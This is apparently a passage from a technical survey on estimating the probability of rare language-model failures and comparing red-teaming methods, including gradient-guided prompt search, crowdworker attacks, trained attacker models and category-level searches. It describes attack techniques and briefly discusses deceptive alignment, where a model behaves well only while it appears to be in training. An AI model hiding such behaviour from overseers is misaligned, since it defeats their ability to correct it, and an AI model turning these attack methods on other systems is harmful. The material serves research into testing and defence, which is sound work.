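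ITGIS fails if the model instead emits *t* whenever the two tokens are identical. Every token then has the same effect when averaged over the other position, so ITGIS has no basis for favouring any of them.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can handle such interactions because it scores the whole prompt. Its altered distribution is

$$q(c) \propto D(c)\,\exp\bigl(\ell_t(c)/T\bigr),$$

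where ℓₜ(*c*) is the model's score for *t* after reading *c*. The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses a gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to *q*. The proposals are adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

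### Extrapolating from activations

Both importance samplers give an estimate of zero if they find no prompts that produce the token. Wu and Hilton's other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts and extrapolate from its internal values.

The simpler method, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each prompt. It then fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and estimates how much of the curve lies where the target would have the highest score.

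*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) works on the activations just before the model's final step. It rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated, then splits each activation into a component *a* along one direction and a remainder *b*. It chooses a direction in which a short move makes *t* the top token. QLD then pairs the *a* from each prompt with the *b* from every prompt, and estimates the probability of *t* as the share of pairs that would make the model emit it. About 65,000 prompts give 4.3 billion pairs, and sorting avoids the need to check them one by one.

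Pairing helps when *t* requires both a fairly large *a* and a suitable *b*, because ordinary prompts rarely supply the two together. In an ideal case with an even split, QLD needs only about 1/√*Z* prompts to detect the event, or 10,000 for an event with a probability of one in 100 million. Pairing does not help if *t* depends on *a* alone.

The method also assumes that *a* and *b* are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose each is extreme in one prompt in 1,000, the two are never extreme in the same prompt, and the model emits *t* only when both are extreme. The true probability of *t* is then zero, but QLD would estimate one in a million.

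### How the four methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate Ẑ by the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

$$\frac{Z}{\hat Z} - \ln\frac{Z}{\hat Z} - 1.$$

It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too low gets the same score whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in 100,000. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, with a score of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

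The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance samplers often gave. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that raised zeros to a small positive number. These are the average losses over the eight distributions, with the best constant guess standing in for random sampling:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
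|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average for every model. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But the results differed greatly between distributions. On Spanish words, QLD beat MHIS for all three models.

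MHIS, the best method, was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the constant guess. Both figures are based on squared error on a logarithmic scale. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from one in 100 million, but they can't show whether a change to the model halved the probability.

### Training against an estimate

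Although extrapolation performed worse, Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because developers could use it in training. If an estimate of the failure probability is a differentiable function of the model's weights, training can reduce that estimate.

With importance sampling, only prompts that produced the failure contribute to the estimate. Lowering the estimate therefore means finding such prompts and training on them, which is the standard method of *adversarial training*. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. QLD can give a positive estimate even without a failing prompt, so it could still provide a training signal.

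They give an extreme example in which search is impractical but estimation is easy. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of any given hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only after a secret signal could pose a similar problem for red-teaming.

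QLD is far from solving the problem. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to the assumption of independence. Training against such an estimate might also make things worse, because the model could learn to lower the estimate by changing how *a* and *b* vary together, without changing the true probability. Wu and Hilton didn't run this kind of training, so this concern is theoretical.

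### A scoring rule that accepts zeros

The fitted curve in Wu and Hilton's scoring is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ranking. Fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu compared the raw estimates instead, using a new rule called the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*:

$$Z^{\alpha-2}\int_Z^{\hat Z}\frac{t-Z}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when Ẑ is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both score about 3. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Like that loss, the new rule is *proper*, meaning a forecaster who is unsure of the true value gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

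With raw estimates, the importance samplers lost their lead because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, especially for rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the overestimation comes from outliers in the activations, which can survive the rescaling that is supposed to make *a* and *b* behave independently.

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε. At α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a token with probability one in ten million scores about 330, over a hundred times the score for a tenfold error. A few zeros can therefore dominate an average. They report that the ranking stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, so the importance samplers' poor result doesn't depend on the choice of ε within that range.

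On average, the older method, QLD, beat multilevel splitting of activations only when underestimates were penalized more than overestimates. The splitting method's estimates were centred closer to the truth than QLD's but varied more from token to token.

The splitting method shares QLD's main weakness, because its fitted approximation of normal activations treats the rescaled directions as independent. Its accuracy also depends on the shape of the fitted curves, since replacing the heavy-tailed curves with bell curves made the error during tuning about five times as large. The search can also end at activations that no prompt produces.

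Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with probability one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%. This error is much smaller than the estimators' errors, but it makes comparisons for these tokens less precise.

A tester deciding whether to release a model might prefer QLD's overestimates to a method that sometimes underestimates the probability of a failure by a factor of 100. But QLD's estimates are not upper bounds. QLD could underestimate the probability for a larger model or a longer output, and neither study tested models with more than four layers or outputs longer than one token.

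### Prompts made from random numbers

All the estimators in this comparison need access to the model's weights or activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. They looked for two failures: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers made almost entirely of repeated phrases. Both waste computing power, and both have a graded score that can show when a search is getting closer to a failure.

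A staged search has to move from a promising prompt to others like it, without losing track of how likely each one is. RareTrap does this by building every prompt from a list *z* of 200 random numbers, drawn from the standard bell curve. A small open model called the *surrogate*, usually Qwen3-0.6B, supplies the vocabulary. Inside a language model each token corresponds to a point in a space of many dimensions, its *embedding*. For each of 40 positions, RareTrap converts the list into a point in the surrogate's space,

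$$e_i(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_i z,$$

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. The mean μ and covariance *C* come from the surrogate's own embeddings, so the points spread out roughly as its tokens do. *Q* carries the 200 numbers into the larger space, and *R*ᵢ rotates them differently for each position. The program draws these matrices at random once and then keeps them fixed.

The search uses multilevel splitting with adaptive levels. At each level, it keeps the 100 of 1,000 lists whose prompts led to the worst answers. It then makes small random changes to them until it has 1,000 lists again, accepting a change only if the answer is still at least as bad as the cut-off. Because the prompts themselves change, the search also works with greedy decoding.

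With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Each cut-off kept a tenth of the prompts, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The search used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure.

For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly every such answer, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. Random sampling with the same 1,900 prompts would have found about 25 of them. Both commercial models sampled their answers, so these figures reflect randomness in both the prompts and the answers. They also reflect the providers' safeguards, such as a safety filter that blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude.

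Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models with greedy decoding, in 40 combinations of model, surrogate and failure. In 16 of these combinations, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the failure, and the program stopped there. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The formula ignores grammar and meaning, so the prompts are strings of tokens that no ordinary user would type. The 100% for Phi-4-reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the model never stops writing. Eshra and colleagues call the probabilities controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. They show how a model responds to a certain kind of meaningless input, which might interest a company worried about corrupted data or attackers who try to run up its costs.

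The choice of surrogate matters too. Two recent open models faced prompts from two different surrogates:

| Model and failure | Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, 20,000 tokens | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 20,000 tokens | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, repetition | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% |

Qwen3.8-27B's repetition rate differs by a factor of more than 50 between two equally artificial sets of prompts. The two models rank in the same order in both columns, but their repetition rates are nearly equal with one surrogate and differ by a factor of seven with the other. Using the same surrogate for both models makes the comparison fair, but the results may not generalize to other surrogates.

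The formula affects the result even when the surrogate stays the same. Eshra and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as its own surrogate and tried a simpler formula that ignores how the embeddings are spread. At least a quarter of the prompts from the full formula reached the length limit, compared with fewer than one in 20 from the simpler one.

The search seems sound for moderately rare failures. In four cases, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from random sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

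### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

An obvious way to avoid artificial prompts is to collect realistic ones, but a tester can afford far fewer of them than users will send. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict the worst prompt in a large set from the worst prompts in a small one. They begin by measuring the failure probability *p* of each prompt in the small set, even if no sampled answer has failed. Each probability becomes a score,

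$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with *p*. If one prompt in *n* scores above ψₙ, results on the extremes of random samples suggest that, for large *n*, the relationship is close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. Solving for the failure probability *p*ₙ that one prompt in *n* exceeds gives

$$-\ln p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

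The slope *a* is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks as *n* grows and *p*ₙ rises towards 1. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in *n*. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then fail about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

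The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the tested models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both now old. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, a failure meant that the model produced one fixed harmful sentence.

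The forecast based on the top ten scores had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. The simpler forecast was too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they make a model look safe.

The typical forecast was off by less than a factor of 50, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make the slope of the line badly wrong, and the method doesn't show when this has happened.

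The errors were much smaller when the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the failure. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of cases, because a failure had to be common enough to show up in 100 or 500 answers per prompt. The sampling also took a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing it with importance sampling for each prompt, a method Angell and colleagues later used for a different purpose.

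### When users send different prompts

A very low failure probability under a test distribution is useful only if it limits the probability in use. Suppose no prompt is more than *R* times as likely in use as in the test. Adding up over the failing prompts gives

$$Z_{\text{use}} \le R\,Z_{\text{test}}.$$

If *R* is 1,000, a failure with a probability of one in a billion in the test has a probability of at most one in a million in use. This is a reason to estimate probabilities that look too small to matter.

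However, *R* is enormous for the artificial distributions. Each word in a real sentence is far more likely given the preceding words than it would be in a random list. If the difference averages a factor of 50, a user is more than 10⁴² times as likely to produce a particular 25-word sentence as a program that draws words independently. We then cannot infer anything about real prompts from a test probability of one in a billion. Attackers are an even harder case, because someone who knows one failing prompt can send it every time.

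Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every prompt possible in deployment a nonzero probability. They want to detect *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. A method that could estimate very low probabilities might expose such a model without anyone having to guess which prompts trigger the bad behavior. They add that a catastrophe would have to be defined strictly, or outputs from random prompts would meet the definition by accident. The estimates would also have to reach probabilities far below one in a billion, the limit of their tests.

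Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets of prompts from the same source, so their forecast errors don't account for a change in the kind of prompt. They propose drawing prompts from past queries or a limited trial with real users, but note that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. After release, a company could keep measuring the highest failure probability among incoming prompts and refitting the line. The forecast would then follow what users send, always with some delay.

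## Red-teaming when the failure has not been specified

Every search described so far, including the searches over prompts for a fixed output, needed a failure test, so someone had to think of the failure first. *Red-teaming*, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly, can start from a much less specific goal, such as getting the model to say something harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that testers often use red-teaming to find "unknown unknowns" without trying to measure how common they are.

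### Paying people to attack a model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that collected 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on chat models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The instructions suggested topics but did not define harm. In each attack, a worker talked to a model, usually for one to four turns. The model offered two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation.

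Reviewers then tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Hate speech and discrimination were among the most common topics, but attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. A reply that helps someone cheat may contain no blacklisted words. Other attacks used indirect questions to draw out misinformation, or asked for personal details and got addresses that the model had apparently invented. The reviewers had 20 tags and still often used "Other", so Ganguli and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of tags would be complete.

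Without a definition of failure, people disagree about what counts as one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 when the researchers reduced it to yes or no. The choice of measure also affected the main result. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack according to scores from a model trained to rate harmlessness, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

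The number of attacks is a poor measure of how much of the possible harm they covered. About 50 people made 80% of them, and some workers reused one template with different words filled in. The models were trained on Python code, but nobody asked for a malicious program. The researchers themselves got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the collected data.

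### Questions written by another model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crowdworkers with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The target was a chatbot also built on Gopher. Gopher produced half a million different questions when prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone. A classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

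The researchers then looked for phrases that often appeared in offensive replies. Some, such as "an idiot", would be easy to blacklist, since the classifier marked 82% of the replies containing it as offensive. But "this joke" also ranked high, with 48% of replies marked as offensive, because the chatbot often repeated jokes about people with dyslexia. A filter for that phrase would block slightly more harmless replies than offensive ones. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an earlier set of attacks written by people.

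Further tests found harms that depend on more than the wording of a reply:

- Among replies to 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a number. Many were invented, but 479 different numbers were in the training data, including around 200 helplines. The chatbot gave some of these in the wrong context, such as a suicide hotline in answer to a general question about whom to call. A regular expression can find the number but can't tell whether it suits the question.
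- In 1,709 of the half-million replies, at least 13 consecutive words came from the training data. Detecting this requires the training data itself.
- Gopher also wrote 10,000 names of groups and many question templates to fill with them. The share of offensive replies varied greatly between groups, and was high for white men, for example. The researchers attribute this to the text that set up the chatbot's character.

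Bias between groups is a failure of the whole distribution of replies, because a model can treat two groups differently without any single reply being unacceptable. Constrained sampling can estimate and compare the probability of an offensive reply for each group, but only for groups the tester has listed. Having a model write the list finds comparisons the tester might not have tried, although it has also produced useless entries, such as gnomes.

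### Building the failure test from the model's outputs

Perez and colleagues needed a classifier for offensive text before they began. Casper and colleagues started with only a rough idea of the harm and built the classifier from the target model's outputs. They divided the work into three steps: explore, establish and exploit.

To *explore*, they draw many outputs by random sampling and convert each into a list of numbers that reflects its content. An algorithm then groups similar outputs into clusters and takes an equal number from each. Unusual kinds of output therefore make up a larger share than they would in a plain random sample, but kinds that the original sample missed are still missing. In their first experiment, they drew 80,000 sentences from GPT-2 XL. A kind of sentence that the model writes once in a million times would have a 92% chance of being absent from that sample.

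To *establish* a measure of failure, people label the selected outputs, and the researchers train a classifier on the labels. Their main experiment looked for false statements by GPT-3. Contractors used common knowledge to label 20,000 of its statements true or false, but many were opinions, or too vague or obscure to fit either label. The researchers therefore added a third label, "neither", which they probably would not have known they needed without reading the outputs. Two people labelled each statement, and they agreed on 60.5% of the statements.

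To *exploit* the classifier, they train a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make GPT-3 produce text the classifier labels false. The classifier labeled 30% of the original statements false, compared with 74% of the text produced from the attacker's prompts. Most of these prompts were about American politics.

For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims. The attack appeared even more successful with this classifier, which labeled 95% of the outputs false. But when the researchers read these outputs, they found mostly violent or nonsensical text that made no claim. The classifier had only two labels, true and false, and the attack had found text that it reliably labeled false. Training on labels from ChatGPT, which matched the human labels on 54% of the statements, led to the same problem.

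The comparison shows that a classifier trained on the wrong data can make a search useless. It is weaker evidence that the attack with the better classifier found many falsehoods, because that classifier recognised only 44% of the false statements in a held-out set, and the 74% figure is based on its labels rather than human ones. Many of the paper's example outputs are also garbled fragments about politicians that are hard to call true or false.

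The first two steps produce a failure test, so a tester could replace the third with constrained sampling. The tester would then search for falsehoods in replies to ordinary prompts instead of generating new prompts. This search would be just as vulnerable to the classifier's mistakes.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Researchers usually train attackers by *reinforcement learning*, in which the attacker writes prompts, gets a reward for each and becomes more likely to write those that earned a high reward. Let *a*(*c*) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt *c*, and *r*(*c*) the average reward for it. Training maximises

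$$\sum_c a(c)\,r(c).$$

Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 and another 0.8. An attacker that always writes the first averages 0.9, while one that alternates averages 0.85. The best strategy is therefore to repeat a single prompt, even if thousands of others work almost as well.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model that the attacker started as. If that model writes prompt *c* with probability *a*₀(*c*) and the penalty has weight β, the best attacker is

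$$a(c) \propto a_0(c)\,\exp\bigl(r(c)/\beta\bigr).$$

This attacker writes the better of two equally natural prompts 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 0.1, and 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. A strong penalty preserves variety but keeps the attacker close to a model that isn't good at finding failures. With their weakest penalty, Perez and colleagues got offensive replies to more than 40% of questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", for example in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

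Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point to a second cause, which is that the usual reward doesn't encourage an attacker to try something new. Even an attacker that still makes random choices can therefore keep returning to a few prompts that worked before. Casper and colleagues had met the same problem. When they removed a term that rewarded differences between prompts, their attacker against GPT-3 wrote the same prompt 61 times in 100.

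### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues borrow a solution from *curiosity-driven exploration*, which researchers developed for programs that have to explore an unfamiliar environment. For a prompt *c* and the target model's reply *x*, the attacker's reward becomes

$$R(x) - \beta \log\frac{a(c)}{a_0(c)} - \lambda_E \log a(c) + \lambda_1 B_1(c) + \lambda_2 B_2(c).$$

*R*(*x*) is the toxicity of the reply, and the second term is the usual penalty. The third rewards the attacker for writing prompts to which it assigns low probability, which keeps its choices random. *B*₁ falls as a prompt's wording becomes more similar to that of earlier prompts, and *B*₂ falls as its meaning does. A prompt that works therefore gets a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it. Casper and colleagues' term compares prompts only within the current batch, so their attacker can return to a prompt from an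 earlier batch without losing any reward.

The extra terms made the attacker's prompts more varied without making them less effective, and the attacker also got more toxic replies from instruction-following models. The third term, which adds randomness, slightly increased variety in meaning when used alone but did not change variety in wording. Raising the attacker's temperature helped more, but less than the full method.

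Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with extensive safety training that had produced no toxic replies in its developers' own test. Their attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier marked as toxic. The examples in the main text make that number hard to trust. In one, the model says college football is not a real or safe sport, and in another, it tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model. These replies are strange, and perhaps rude, but few people would call them toxic. An attacker rewarded for novelty will also find new ways to fool the classifier.

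### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Another way to avoid repetition is to change what the attacker is aiming for. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of looking for the object with the highest reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, use this method to train attackers. Their reward for a prompt is

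$$R(c) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log s(c,x)\bigr]\right) a_0(c)^{1/\gamma},$$

where *s*(*c*, *x*) is the probability, according to a judge, that reply *x* is toxic. The first factor favours prompts that get toxic replies, and the second favours natural language. The constants β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. Training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{K\,a(c)}{R(c)}\right)^2,$$

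where *K* is a number that the program learns along with the attacker. If this loss is zero for every prompt, then *a*(*c*) = *R*(*c*)/*K*, and *K* must be the sum of all the rewards.

Here is how three equally natural prompts would share the attacker's output if the judge always gave their replies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

| What the attacker aims for | Score 0.9 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
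| Highest reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportion to reward, β = 1 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Proportion to reward, β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

Proportional sampling is closely related to the constrained distribution. If the first factor were the prompt's failure probability and γ were 1, the attacker would draw each prompt in proportion to how many failures it causes when the original model *a*₀ writes the prompts. *K* would then be the probability that a prompt from *a*₀ leads to a failure. With the actual reward, *K* does not have this meaning, and Lee and colleagues use it only for training.

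The second stage of their method moves further from proportional sampling. The researchers found it hard to choose β and γ well, especially for targets with safety training, where few prompts earn a high reward. They therefore save every first-stage prompt that passes a threshold for both toxicity and naturalness, then retrain the original model to imitate the saved prompts, weighting each equally.

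They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on that model and ten others. They used Llama-Guard, a judge model, to classify the replies as toxic or not.

| Attacker | Toxic replies from Gemma-2b-it | Toxic replies from the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% for nine, 91% for one |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
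| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

The attacker with the highest success rate against Gemma-2b-it, 98%, had learned to write almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt was useless against most other models. The success rate comes from counting what is in effect one failure about a thousand times.

Success and variety have to be judged together, because even random questions would score well on variety. Lee and colleagues measure variety by the average *cosine distance* between prompts, which is 0 for prompts with the same meaning and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the two-stage attacker succeeded 63% of the time with an average distance of 0.68. The attacker with novelty rewards had a higher average distance, 0.85, but never succeeded.

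The zero for novelty rewards seems to conflict with the 196 prompts that Hong and colleagues found against the same Llama model. The judge is a likely reason, since Llama-Guard would probably not classify odd remarks about football as toxic. Lee and colleagues also had to set up the novelty-reward method themselves, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of the novelty rewards need tuning for each model and task.

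Variety in attack prompts matters too when they are used to repair a model. Gemma-2b-it trained to refuse the two-stage attacker's prompts also resisted the other trained attackers, but training it on any of the other attackers' prompts left it vulnerable to the two-stage attacker.

### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

A trained attacker writes fluent prompts, but users may never send a particular prompt, and a slightly different wording may get a harmless reply. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for descriptions of categories of queries, such as those in Chinese about family roles.

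The failure they look for is a breach of a *character specification*, a list of principles for how an assistant should behave. They took 12 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as that the assistant should not be sexist or claim a personal life history. The search uses four trained models:

- A *category generator* writes descriptions of queries.
- A *query generator* writes realistic queries that fit a description.
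- A *reward model* for each principle scores how badly a reply breaks it.
- A *filter model* can exclude queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

To make the queries realistic, the researchers collected 1.4 million real ones from public datasets, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each in ten sentences, and trained both generators on the resulting pairs. To test a category, the program generates 16 queries that fit it, sends them to the target model and averages the scores of the replies.

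The researchers use two search methods. *Category-level reinforcement learning* trains the category generator to write descriptions that score highly. The query generator stays fixed, so the queries within each category remain varied and natural. *Query–category iteration* involves no training. It keeps the five highest-scoring queries found and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet what they have in common. It then drops some of the shared features to see which matter, and also tries random categories. Each run quickly settles on a category that depends on its starting point, so the researchers run 15 searches in parallel.

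They compared both methods with picking categories at random. Every method could send 102,400 queries to the target model, enough for 6,400 random categories. These are the scores of the best category found, averaged over three runs:

| Target model and principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
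| Llama-3.1-8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods beat random choice by a wide margin here and in every other setting the researchers tried. Iteration reached high scores with fewer queries. The scores have no natural unit, because the reward model was trained only on comparisons between pairs of replies. If one reply scores 2 points higher than another, the model estimates an 88% chance that it is the worse of the two, but no score marks the point at which a reply becomes a breach. The comparison also left out the filter, so some of the winning categories may consist of queries that ask directly for bad behaviour.

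Separate searches with the filter on produced the more interesting findings. Across both kinds of search, the researchers tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as insurance fraud, when asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 described having had a childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule over humanity when asked for a long-range timeline of technology. Rahn and colleagues report that this was much more likely if the query was in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect that models pick up such accidental associations when developers train them on separate datasets for different purposes.

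A tester could hardly have written failure tests for these in advance, because nobody would think to search for invented childhood memories in essays about a holiday. A person still has to judge some of the findings. For example, the principle on AI supremacy forbids threatening humanity or advocating rule by AI, but a timeline that predicts such rule doesn't necessarily do either.

### Attack success rate and failure probability

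Red-teaming papers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that lead to a failure. If *f*(*c*) is the failure probability of prompt *c*, and *D*(*c*) is the probability that a user sends that prompt, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \sum_c a(c)\,f(c), \qquad \text{failure probability} = \sum_c D(c)\,f(c).$$

The share of test questions that draw a bad reply depends on the attacker as much as on the target. Perez and colleagues' chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions in one set and more than 40% in another, judged by the same classifier. The 3.7% is close to a failure probability, because Gopher generated those questions without being steered toward provocative ones. But it holds only for questions of that kind, and the researchers removed duplicates, so common questions count for less.

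The two quantities can also rank models differently. In the earlier example, both models have an average failure probability of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts, but the first fails with that probability on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt and never on the others. The best possible attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time against the first model and every time against the second.

Results also depend on how testers count successes. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, workers saw eight replies in a four-turn conversation and called about 35% of their attacks successful. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one failure would occur in 34% of such conversations. *Comparison requires valid measurement* therefore asks testers to define exactly what a success rate should estimate before they compare two rates. It also asks them to check that complying with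 each test prompt would really be harmful, and to correct for judges that make more mistakes on one system than on another.

A tester who knows *a*(*c*) and *D*(*c*) can convert the results of an attack into a failure probability by importance-weighting each prompt by *D*(*c*)/*a*(*c*). Both probabilities are easy to compute if *D* is a language model. But an attacker that has converged on one prompt would be a poor proposal distribution, and a varied attacker would be much better.

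Abstractive red-teaming comes closer to estimating a failure probability because it samples ordinary queries within each category. People could label the replies to find the share that break the principle, but the tester would still need to know how much of the traffic falls into the category. Each added detail makes a category rarer. If a category has four independent features, each true of one query in 20, only one query in 160,000 fits it. A system that answers a billion queries a day would still get about 6,000 of them.

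### What each method requires

| Method | What the tester must specify | Access to the target | Realism of prompts | Variety of failures | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained sampling and tree search | Exact failure test | Next-token probabilities | Tester supplies the prompts | Only the specified kind | Estimate or bound |
| Human attackers | A broad instruction | Replies | Natural but hostile | Wide, with gaps | No |
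| Questions from an untrained attacker | Topic and classifier | Replies | Natural | Wide | For those questions only |
| Explore, establish, exploit | A rough idea, then labels | Replies; activations help | Often garbled | Moderate | No |
| Attacker trained for reward alone | Classifier | Replies | Fluent but repetitive | Very low | No |
| Novelty rewards or GFlowNet | Classifier | Replies | Fairly natural | High when it succeeds | No |
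| Abstractive red-teaming | Principles and a reward model for each | Replies | Modelled on real queries | Wide within and between categories | Per category, with extra labelling |

Most automated red-teaming also starts by specifying the failure with a classifier. The classifier does not specify which prompts cause the failure, and a broad one covers many kinds of harm. Only the crowdworkers and the first two steps of Casper and colleagues' method leave the failure itself undefined, and both require people to read a great deal of text.

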